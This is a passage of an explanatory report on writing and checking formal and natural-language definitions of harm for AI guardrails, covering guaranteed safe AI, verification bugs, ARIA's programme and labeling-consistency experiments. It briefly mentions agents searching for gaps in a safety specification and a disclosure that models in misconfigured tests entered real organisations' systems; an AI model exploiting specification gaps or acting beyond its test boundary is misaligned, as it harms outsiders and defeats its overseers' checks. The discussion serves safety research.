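Dalrymple and colleagues require that a specification can, at least in principle, be satisfied completely. One reason is to relieve the pressure to optimise that comes from an open-ended reward, where the agent can always gain by going further. Once an action meets the specification, the agent has nothing to gain by pushing the measure further.

However, it removes the pressure only from the specification. Every storage plan in the earlier example satisfied the limit on harm, and the agent still had a reason to look for the cheapest. To protect against harm that the definition omits, the designer would also have to limit how hard the agent pursues its task. Suppose the hospital asks for a certain saving and a quarter of the permitted plans achieve it, including all those that delete needed scans. An agent that picks at random from that quarter will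 choose a harmful plan 8 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for an agent that picks the cheapest of 100 plans. The random choice will save less money on average.

Skalse and colleagues list *quantilizers* among the alternatives to maximising a reward. Roughly, a quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options. If the fraction is a quarter, any kind of harm is at most four times as likely as it would be with a random choice from all the options. This limit is useful because it holds even for harms that nobody has defined. It is less reassuring if random choices are already dangerous, or if the agent repeats the choice thousands of times.

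Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal account of what the AI should optimise, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers training on human feedback, where a learned reward model replaces the specification and is usually much harder to read. But it doesn't reduce the harm that a definition misses, and some methods need less definition in advance. Imitation learning copies what people do, and the mentor-based agents rely on precedent. A person reviewing the storage plan might also notice needed scans on the deletion list and stop the plan, even if nobody had written down that losing them was a harm.

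## How formal safety specifications are written, checked and found wanting

Engineers wrote formal specifications for aircraft controllers and medical devices long before anyone proposed them for general-purpose AI. A typical one requires a robot to avoid collisions or a drone to stay inside a safe region. Harm is a much broader idea, but the engineering record shows how careful people make mistakes even in these far simpler definitions, and how they find those mistakes.

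### From no specification to a complete one

Dalrymple and colleagues rate specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies their scale to the hospital server.

| Level | Kind of specification | What it might look like in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent deletes whatever its training leads it to delete |
| 1 | A pool of human judges assesses safety | Doctors review a sample of deletions |
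| 2 | A black-box AI interprets a text in natural language | A language model applies "do not injure patients" |
| 3 | People write formal rules for limited properties | The agent never deletes the only copy of a file |
| 4 | A logical formula uses neural networks to recognise some human concepts | A trained classifier decides which states count as injuries |
| 5 | AI writes the parts and people audit all of them | AI drafts rules for scans, letters and prescriptions, and staff check each rule |
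| 6 | People write formal rules for comprehensive properties | Experts formalise every way in which a lost record can injure somebody |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same encoding would serve the hospital and everyone else |

The levels are not ordered by how likely each kind of specification is to work. A level 7 specification would cover every harm, but nobody knows how to write one. Most of the routine engineering examples belong at level 3. At level 2, anyone can write the sentence, but the result depends on how an opaque model interprets it, which the next part examines through experiments. Level 4 has the same weakness in a less visible form, because people can read the formula but not the network that classifies injuries.

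Sometimes engineers can avoid a difficult definition by specifying the whole system instead of one component. Nobody can formally define correct pedestrian recognition for a car's camera software, but it is fairly easy to require that the car does not hit anything. In other cases an existing system can serve as the specification. When an AI translates a program from one language into another, the new program has to behave like the old one. This saves a lot of work, but any harmful behaviour in the old program will also meet the specification unless a separate rule excludes it.

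### A rule in probabilistic temporal logic

Formal specifications often use a *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest PCTL, or probabilistic computation tree logic, which also handles probabilities. A rule for the hospital server could read:

P≥1 [ G ( delete ⇒ P≤0.001 [ F≤30 injured ] ) ]

G means "at every step", and F≤30 means "at some point within 30 steps". If a step is one day, the formula requires that, with probability 1, whenever the agent deletes a file, the chance that a patient is injured in the next 30 days is at most 0.001. A verifier can check this mechanically if it has a suitable world model.

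The logic defines "whenever", "within" and "at most" exactly, but not *delete* or *injured*. The modeller attaches those last two labels to states of the world model, and the logic works the same way whatever they stand for.

If the label *injured* covers every injury in the hospital, the formula forbids every deletion, because somebody will probably be hurt falling out of bed within the month. The modeller has to restrict the label to injuries that a missing record causes, and then has to define causation, which raises the difficulties of the causal accounts. The label *delete* can be too narrow. An agent that overwrites a scan with a blank image has not deleted a file, so the formula does not restrict the overwriting.

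PCTL also compares a probability only with a fixed number, so the formula cannot express whether deleting a file is riskier than leaving it alone. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann wants specifications to include counterfactual queries too. Her example limits the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. This would handle the case of the patient who falls out of bed anyway, but it would again assume that doing nothing is an acceptable baseline.

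### Screening DNA and giving advice

How much the labels leave open depends on the task. Dalrymple and colleagues list, among the easier early projects, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its specification can be a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for how close a match has to be. Software can compare each order with the list without predicting what happens in anyone's body. An expert who notices that a virus is missing can add it. The specification still leaves some harm uncovered. It can miss a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, or one that a customer orders in harmless-looking pieces and joins later.

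The fuller version of the service covers anything that could damage health, so it needs a general model of disease instead of a list. Two specifications for the same machine can therefore differ enormously in difficulty, which explains much of the later dispute about whether such proofs are realistic.

A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is even harder to specify. The formula would be short, P≥1 [ G ¬harmful_advice ], where ¬ means "not", but all the difficulty would be in deciding when the label harmful_advice applies. "Stop taking your tablets for a week" is harmless advice to someone who takes vitamins but dangerous to someone who takes epilepsy medicine, so the world model has to include the user.

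Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. This removes the need to model every user. But it requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, which is difficult when the network is a black box. The rule also permits any harmful advice that the chatbot believes to be safe.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

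Even a proof of a narrow property depends on assumptions it doesn't check. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or machines crash. The study found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the notoriously difficult rules for staying consistent, even though the team searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular.

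| Where the bug was | Number | Example | Closest part of guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once | Safety specification |
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi's server expected a whole request to arrive in a single read | World model |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report any program as verified | Verifier |

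The *shim layer* is the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The proof relies on the developers' description of how this code behaves. Five of the 11 bugs involved communication, three the disk and three limits on resources such as memory. Nine made servers crash or hang. In one case, Verdi's server erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written a new one, so a crash in between lost data. The proof covered what the code computes but not how much memory it needs, and in another case code that the tools had generated from the verified part ran out of stack memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

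The match with guaranteed safe AI in the last column is only rough, but it suggests that most of the errors concerned how the surroundings behave and few concerned what people wanted. This is limited comfort for anyone defining "harm", because there was a disagreement even about *linearizability*, a term that leaves far less room for misunderstanding. It roughly means that the group of computers behaves like a single computer. Computer scientists had discussed it, and the other properties the three systems had to satisfy, for decades. Fonseca and colleagues expected linearizability to include carrying out each request exactly once. IronFleet's developers already knew that their specification did not guarantee this, but they understood the term differently and did not regard the omission as a bug. They responded by adding a comment to the code. Without that guarantee, a customer who resends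 a payment because the first confirmation got lost could be charged twice.

The proofs did help. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. They say the proofs help because a verified component can fail only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools that hides it. Independent mistakes seldom match, but this protection is much weaker against an agent that searches for the most efficient plan, because the search can lead it into a gap in the definition without a second mistake.

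Other evidence for verification comes from HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Ammann reports that verified components, such as an operating system's core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She adds that the effort of proving has scaled poorly with system size. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues note in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023) that specialists still disagree on whether such proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects.

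### Looking for mistakes in a specification

Engineers can check a program against its specification, but they usually have to check the specification itself indirectly, because the only standard for it is what people had in mind.

Safety engineers begin a *hazard analysis* before anyone writes a formula. They name an accident they want to prevent and work backwards to its causes, often in a diagram called a *fault tree*. In the hospital, a doctor might have to treat a patient without an essential record because the agent deleted it and the backup failed. If each event has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 and the two are independent, the probability of both is at most 1 in a million. But if the agent also manages the backups, the events are not independent, and the engineers learn that they need a rule forbidding the agent to touch the backups. The method works only for accidents that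 somebody thinks of.

Next, people read the specification, which is feasible because it is often shorter and simpler than the program it describes. Readers can still miss flaws. Even Fonseca and colleagues did not notice at first that IronFleet's specification lacked the exactly-once requirement. Ammann expects reading to become more important as AI takes over the work of proving, because people will then mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

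Reviewers also need to watch for rules that cannot fail. A rule such as "if the agent deletes a file, then…" is true of any system in which the label *delete* never applies, perhaps because the modeller attached it to the wrong event. Logicians call this *vacuous truth*. To guard against it, engineers confirm that the condition occurs in some run of the system and that some imaginable system would break the rule.

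Fonseca and colleagues found a closely related error in a test program for Chapar. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message to announce it. Anyone who sees the message should also be able to see the photo. After confirming that the message read "Uploaded", the program was supposed to check that the photo was there. The programmer mistakenly had it check that the message was not empty, so the check passed even if the photo was missing. Replacing one variable name fixed the error.

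A more active way to test a specification is to break the system on purpose and check whether it still passes verification. In the study, researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered system still passed. They also built a tool that randomly alters conditions, blocks updates or removes statements. For three functions, the tool took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled the protection and still passed verification.

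In the hospital, engineers could test the definition of harm by replacing the agent with one that deletes needed scans. If the verifier approves the replacement, the definition is incomplete. But this method worked on IronFleet because the program already contained a protection that the specification lacked, so removing the protection exposed the gap. If neither the agent nor the specification protects scans, a tool has no protection to remove, and a person first has to recognize that scans need protecting.

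Researchers can also test a specification by proving what follows from it. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could set the counter to any value. Nobody would accept such a counter, so the problem was obvious without running any code. They recommend that someone other than the specification's author write these tests. The same advice seems sensible for definitions of harm, where an author and their whole department may share a blind spot.

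Checking can continue after release. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that self-driving cars carry *runtime monitors*, which test whether the world model's assumptions still hold on the road. If they don't hold, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules. The backup is necessary because switching off a moving car's controller is itself dangerous. Another option is to approve a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. Monitors mostly test the world model, not the definition of harm. A monitor can detect that the hospital is losing more records than the model predicts, but only if it has been set up to count lost records.

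### Pedestrians and test boundaries

A monitor is also limited by the categories the system uses. In March 2018 an Uber test car under automated control killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not allow for pedestrians outside crossings. The car detected her more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The Board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures as one of the contributing factors.

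A formal rule against hitting pedestrians would not have protected her if it relied on the car's own classification of her. A monitor that looked for pedestrians outside crossings would have failed for the same reason. A rule against hitting any solid object would have covered her. This is a good argument for specifying the behaviour of the whole car.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had led its models into the systems of real organisations. A rule in a specification such as "attack only what is inside the test" protects outsiders only if the boundary of the test is where its designers think it is.

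These cases cannot show how often an AI verifier would approve something harmful. Uber and Anthropic were not relying on a formal proof, and the three distributed systems were prototypes without AI. One team found the sixteen bugs, and there may have been more. The cases do show that competent people overlook assumptions about a system's surroundings even when they have strong reasons to check them. They may understate the risk from capable agents, because a network duplicates messages by accident, while an agent might search for a weakness. On the other hand, a verifier for the Uber car would have required its designers to write down where they assumed pedestrians could be, and a reviewer might have objected.

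### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees against the major AI threats are unrealistic in the near term. His main point is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make its computer fail during the landing, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of it.

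He also doubts that anyone can build the necessary models. He thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people requires simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state, and a project at Google took years to map a millionth of a human brain. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar complaint about DNA screening, saying that it requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

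Misinformation is also hard to define. A chatbot's developer does not know who will read an answer or where they will repost it, so it is unclear whose mind to model. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so Dickson asks whether it should count as misinformation or fact.

One reader replied that Dickson was attacking proposals nobody had made, because checking an order against certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating bodies. That is correct for the narrow specification. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe the broad one, which covers every substance that damages health, and Dickson's objection to that specification is strong.

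He overstates his case in two ways, though. He takes the advocates to promise failure rates of zero, while Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of harm. Their world model also doesn't have to make exact predictions, because it can allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier then checks the specification for every one of them. A screening service could likewise treat any order it cannot assess as dangerous. This makes a guarantee possible without simulating a body, but the service would refuse many useful orders.

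Steve Omohundro replied to Dickson for the proponents. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but argued that engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to prove, so they do not have to verify whatever system they are given. When other readers pressed him, he said his focus was protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, using software that has no security holes and hardware that does not leak secret keys.

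That is a more modest goal, and another participant in the same discussion explained why the difference matters. Proving that nobody can break into a program is plausible, because its owner can write down what the program should do. Proving that the program will not damage anything else is harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and to rule this out, the specification would have to describe every way the rest of the world can be harmed. The objection applies even if proofs took no effort to produce.

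Proponents tend to demonstrate their methods on tasks that don't have this difficulty. *Provably Safe AI*, another talk published by FAR.AI, describes an automated method that converted a black box trained to add numbers into a Python program and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. This result is useful, but addition is easy to specify because everyone agrees on what a correct sum is.

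The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson accepts that it will help with proving theorems, but sees little sign that it will transform modelling and specification before superintelligence arrives, by which time he thinks it would be too late. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and thought this would lead to many safety applications. AI has since advanced fast enough that the British programme changed its plans, but faster proving does not resolve the question about the database.

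Dickson's last objection is that the owner of a machine cannot easily tell whether a proof describes that machine or a different one. The user of an online chatbot has no way to tell. He concludes that proofs would require intensive, continuous inspections. Ammann lists this among the problems that her programme still has to solve. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. Part of the argument is that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, although engineers often solve particular NP-complete problems without much trouble.

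### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas described here is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

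ARIA has changed the plan considerably. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published, Dalrymple said he had stopped the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. Ammann says the direction changed because AI has advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

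ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. The projects test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and ways of containing AI agents. ARIA divided the call for proposals into one track for teams that build and verify components and another for a team that attacks them. The second track could be a good check on specifications, because a successful attack on a verified component would point to a missing requirement, a false assumption or a faulty tool.

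ARIA's published plans for specifications contain more aims than results. Ammann wants a common formal language for stating models, specifications and the evidence that a system satisfies them. She also wants tools that help people write specifications, translate between informal wishes and formulas, and find out what the people affected care about. ARIA has funded six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to study how specifications can reflect society's values. The goal is to get specifications close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection.

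The most concrete work ARIA describes in this area concerns the supply of medicines. A team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes. Interviews are a sensible way to learn which failures matter before formalising them. But neither the programme page nor the 2026 plan presents a finished specification of harm, for supply chains or in general.

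ARIA's move to cybersecurity makes harm easier to define. A requirement that a program never reveal a secret key is much closer to the list of forbidden sequences than to a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. The move also brings the programme closer to what Dickson thought formal verification could achieve. It does not prove him right about the harder cases, because ARIA does not say that it changed course after trying and failing to specify harm.

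## Experiments on whether people and models apply a definition consistently

A definition of harm in ordinary words is much easier to write than a formula, but a guardrail that uses the definition in words depends on how a language model reads it. The 2026 Scientist AI design requires the predictor only to keep the designers' intended reading among those it considers plausible, not to identify it as the single right one. Experiments in which people and language models label conversations give some indirect evidence on whether a model would do this.

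### Keeping the intended reading in play

Bengio and colleagues call the requirement *semantic coverage*. A predictor has it if it does not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically rule it out. Any remaining doubt about what the words mean then appears as uncertainty in the predictor's answers, which can lead the guardrail to withhold them.

This is a weak requirement, and a guardrail may need more. In the earlier toxin example, the answer raised the risk from 1 to 30 per cent on one reading, and the guardrail withheld the answer when that reading had a weight of 10 per cent. If the weight is only 5 per cent, the average risk is 2.45 per cent and the excess in log-odds is 0.91, which is below the threshold of 1. The guardrail then releases the answer, though few people would say that a system has confidently excluded a reading with a weight of 5 per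 cent. The guardrail withholds the answer only if the weight is at least about 5.8 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues assume that a predictor with enough data and computation will have semantic coverage. They point out that existing language models understand language well, but add that this does not guarantee that a statement stands for what its author meant. Their main argument is that the predictor uses the same words for a fact and for what people say about it. A report that a patient was injured, its French translation, a doctor's measurement and a relative's denial are all evidence about the same fact. A predictor that attached a private meaning to "injured" would need a longer explanation of this evidence, and training favours shorter explanations.

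The argument is good against bizarre readings but weaker against ordinary ones. People use "patient" both for anyone a hospital treats and for someone in a hospital bed. If both uses appear in a predictor's data, there is reason to keep both, which helps coverage. But the data do not show which use the author of a particular definition intended, or ensure that the intended use gets enough weight to stop an action.

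Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the assumption with *minimal pairs*, sentences that differ in only one respect. The table applies their main tests to the hospital.

| Test | Pair of statements | What the predictor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact or claim | "A patient was injured" and "The nurse reported that a patient was injured" | Treat them as different statements |
| Translation | "A patient was injured" and "Un patient a été blessé" | Give both the same probability |
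| Contradiction | "A patient was injured" and "No patient was injured" | Give probabilities that add up to 1 |
| Implication | "An outpatient was injured" and "A patient was injured" | Give the second at least the probability of the first |

Only the last of these examples would detect a predictor that takes "patient" to mean someone in a hospital bed. Such a predictor could translate without error and never contradict itself. A tester would have to think of outpatients to write that pair, so the test misses cases that its designer overlooks.

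In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed these tests as future work and reported no results. Experiments on current language models can only partly substitute for them, because Bengio and colleagues do not plan to build their predictor from an already trained model.

### Short and detailed definitions of the same harm

Companies that moderate chatbots already have to turn words like "harassment" into yes-or-no labels. Berlin and Swanda (2026) studied this problem at Cisco's AI security division in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They observe that published lists of harms usually define each category in a sentence or two, and that small differences between definitions can change the share of flagged conversations tenfold.

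The published definitions differ. OpenAI counts harassing language towards any target as harassment. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, allows a chatbot to demean people for their profession, politics or criminal history. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, has no separate category for harassment, so Berlin and Swanda had to assemble one from three of its categories. AEGIS, a list of harms that accompanies another classifier, covers content that encourages people to use regulated substances, including tobacco and alcohol, so read literally it covers recommending a wine.

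To measure the effect, Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, under six definitions of each category. Four were the published ones, and the other two were Cisco's own paragraph and a much longer document that Berlin and Swanda call a *constitution*. The experiment therefore compares the definitions as GPT-5.4 applies them, not the companies' classifiers.

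For hate speech, the definitions and the human labels agreed closely, with any two differing on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, which ranges from piracy to drug manufacture, any two differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000. Harassment fell between these ranges. A guardrail with a short definition of "crime" could therefore block very different requests depending on whose definition the developer used.

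Benchmarks can hide these differences. HarmBench names its categories without defining exactly where each one ends, and two widely used tools for testing AI systems, Promptfoo and Garak, include its prompts. Developers who test a guardrail with these tools adopt HarmBench's boundaries, perhaps without noticing.

### People and models with the same rulebook

Cisco's constitution for harassment is more than 300 lines long. It lists the elements that must all be present, such as a real target and hostile personal intent, gives the order in which to check them, and includes worked examples and rulings on difficult cases. It requires two labels, one for whether the user is trying to cause or obtain harm and one for whether harmful material appears in the conversation.

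Four people and three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) used these documents to label the HarmBench conversations. Berlin and Swanda then counted how often three of the people, or the three models, did not all agree about the user's intent.

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 conversations | Three models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
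| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The gap for harassment amounts to about two of only 392 conversations. The gap for non-violent crime is large, but how piracy is classified may explain much of it. The constitution counts piracy as a non-violent crime, yet three of the four people did not flag a request for a way to download a copyrighted film for free. The set contains about 100 similar requests, and the three people disagreed on about 118 conversations in total.

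Berlin and Swanda also examined 91 cases where most people and most models gave different labels for intent. They found that people tended to put a conversation in one category and neglect others that could also apply. People also flagged alarming words that didn't count under the rules, such as a death threat with no identifiable target. The rules are probably too long for anyone to keep in mind while labelling, whereas a model can reread them for every conversation.

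Another experiment used WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For each category, Berlin and Swanda took 200 conversations that an existing system had marked as suspect and 1,000 that it had not, and weighted the results to match normal traffic. Six models labelled each conversation once using Cisco's paragraph and once using the constitution. The table shows how often two of the models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6, per 1,000 conversations.

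| Category and label | Gemini 3.1, paragraph | Gemini 3.1, constitution | GPT-5.4, paragraph | GPT-5.4, constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, intent | 11.5 | 0.7 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Harassment, content | 5.1 | 1.0 | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| Non-violent crime, intent | 6.2 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Non-violent crime, content | 4.8 | 0.4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| Hate speech, intent | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Hate speech, content | 2.5 | 1.7 | 12.1 | 1.9 |

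The largest improvement was for GPT-5.4 Mini, whose disagreement with Opus about intent to harass fell by a factor of 57, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000. Some of the smaller improvements are within the margins of error.

The detailed definitions clearly made the labels more consistent, but high agreement on rare events doesn't by itself show that the labels are correct. In the traffic that Cisco used for the weighting, about 9 conversations in 1,000 fell under harassment. Two models that never flagged anything would agree on every conversation and miss all the harassment. Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to the constitution's explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI itself. Under the harassment document, the model must also flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present. Some of the gain in agreement therefore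 comes from counting fewer things as harassment, which is an improvement only if those exclusions are right.

Even with the constitutions, the three frontier models disagreed 191 times on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that most of these cases were ambiguous. Each model cited a different, real passage of the constitution. More than 30 cases involved role-play about real people, and in more than 20, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for educational use. Instructing the models to be highly conservative about flagging did not reduce disagreement much, because they already differed in how readily they assumed bad intent from the user.

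The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, made more basic mistakes. In 93 per cent of its disagreements with Opus, it flagged a conversation that Opus had not, often because it reacted to a keyword and ignored the exclusion that followed. The same model can also label a borderline conversation differently between runs. Outsiders cannot check Cisco's rulings because the company has not released the constitutions, which contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour.

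### Principles that invite several readings

Many of the principles that developers give AI systems are far vaguer than Cisco's rulebooks. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether the chatbot's replies in 1,000 WildChat conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. That figure rose above 85 per cent for a rule about equality and another about wanting only what benefits humanity.

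The figures probably overstate how much the models disagree about harm. The conversations were randomly selected from ordinary chatbot use, and most had nothing to do with the rule. Given a pasta recipe, for example, one model may label it compliant because nothing in it conflicts with "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", while another may label it noncompliant because it expresses no such desire. He et al. note that training on such principles does not include a check on whether a rule applies. The five models were also fairly small, and more capable ones might agree more often.

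He and colleagues then compared two ways lawyers read statutes, either narrowly, by staying close to the literal text, or broadly, by following the purpose behind it. When the two readings led to opposite verdicts, models without instructions tended to follow the broad one. But most of them favoured the narrow reading of a rule to avoid "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm", and all of them read a rule about existential risks to humanity broadly. A designer could hardly predict these differences from the wording of the rules. If the designer replaces the model behind a guardrail, the effective definition of harm may change even though the text stays the same.

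One remedy is to tell every model which method of interpretation to use. He and colleagues adapted 12 methods from legal practice and tried each on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, this time using 5,000 conversations. They measured disagreement by *entropy*, which for yes-or-no verdicts is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the group splits evenly. With five models, a four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split 0.97. For all five rules, average entropy was highest or nearly the highest when the models were given no method. But the best method varied by rule, and some methods hardly helped.

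Narrowing the set of permitted methods can increase entropy, although He et al. argue that it cannot because fewer readings remain. If 11 of 12 methods give the answer yes and one gives no, the entropy is 0.41. If only the method that gives no and one of the others are kept, the entropy rises to 1. Prescribing a single method avoids the problem if all models apply that method in the same way.

### Rewriting a rule until the readings agree

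The other remedy in the study changes the rule. One model played 12 interpreters, each using a different legal method. A second, smaller model proposed ten new wordings, and the program kept the one with the lowest average entropy. It repeated this process for up to ten rounds. He and colleagues also tried training the smaller model to rewrite rules by trial and error, with a penalty for changing too many characters.

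The table shows the five rules they rewrote, slightly shortened. The entropy figures come from 5,000 conversations that played no part in the rewriting.

| Original rule for responses | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
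| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Include nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.016 |

An average entropy of 0.413 is about what would result if one of the 12 interpreters dissented in every conversation. An average of 0.016 would result if one interpreter dissented in about one of every 26 conversations and all 12 agreed in the rest. Small edits produced this difference.

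Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning for the revisions in the table. But the first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a ban. He and colleagues mention the torture rule as an example of a subtle change in meaning. A chatbot that discusses torture with complete indifference breaks the old rule because it does not discourage torture, but it arguably follows the new one because it does not promote or condone torture. The revised rules are easier to apply partly because they require less. For example, a pasta recipe doesn't promote torture, so it no longer causes disagreement among the interpreters.

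The procedure does not directly check whether a revised rule keeps its original meaning. A rule that every response satisfies would have an entropy of zero. The penalty for changing the text is only a rough safeguard, because adding the word "not" reverses a rule while changing very few characters. Having people check the meaning gives better protection, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent rule may still not match its author's intent.

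They also lowered the average disagreement, although their theory requires a rule that minimises the worst-case disagreement. The worst case matters more for harm because one rare conversation may get somebody hurt.

The same problem can arise when a model turns an informal request into a formal specification. Suppose hospital staff ask an agent to keep every record that a doctor might need, and a language model translates this into a formula that protects every record opened in the past year. The formula is unambiguous, and a verifier may well prove that the agent obeys it. But a doctor may need a ten-year-old scan that the formula doesn't protect because nobody has opened it since it was taken. The share of specifications that a verifier can prove doesn't measure how often this happens. To measure that, people have to compare each formula with the original request, as the seven reviewers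 did with the rules, or try it on cases where they already know the right answer.

### Agreement on a reading that misses the harm

Cisco's first constitution for harassment, from February 2025, defined it precisely but wrongly. It required an identifiable real target, hostile personal intent and sustained targeting, and it excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench it missed 26 cases of harassment, 65 per cent of the total. Seventeen of these were requests to make up defamatory claims about named politicians, and six were requests with generic targets, such as one about bullying a child. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment.

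A model that followed this definition perfectly would have missed the same cases every time. Berlin and Swanda look for gaps by checking where models disagree. This is a sensible way to find unclear passages, but models may not disagree about a clear rule that excludes the wrong thing. Here, the human labels exposed the error. After several small corrections, a later version still missed 48 per cent, while the false alarm rate fell from 1.7 to 1.2 per cent.

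Sometimes only a minority of annotators notice a gap in a definition. The constitution for hate speech did not mention genocide denial, and Berlin and Swanda call this omission a genuine gap. Only one of the four annotators flagged a request for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was grossly inflated, so a majority vote would have discarded the only sign of the gap.

In the piracy case, too, one person in four flagged the request, but this time the written rule supported flagging it. Berlin and Swanda treat the other three as mistaken because they put their intuition above the document. That is reasonable if the aim is to apply the document, but if the aim is to find out what people count as harm, their disagreement is evidence against the document's ruling.

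Berlin and Swanda cite Röttger and colleagues, who distinguish *prescriptive* labelling, where raters apply the view in the guidelines, from *descriptive* labelling, where they give their own. They also cite Barbara Plank, who argues that differences between raters are worth preserving, and Davani and colleagues, whose method predicts each rater's label separately and does at least as well as predicting the majority label. Guardrail designers need descriptive labels to help them decide what the definition should say, then prescriptive labels to check whether people and models follow it.

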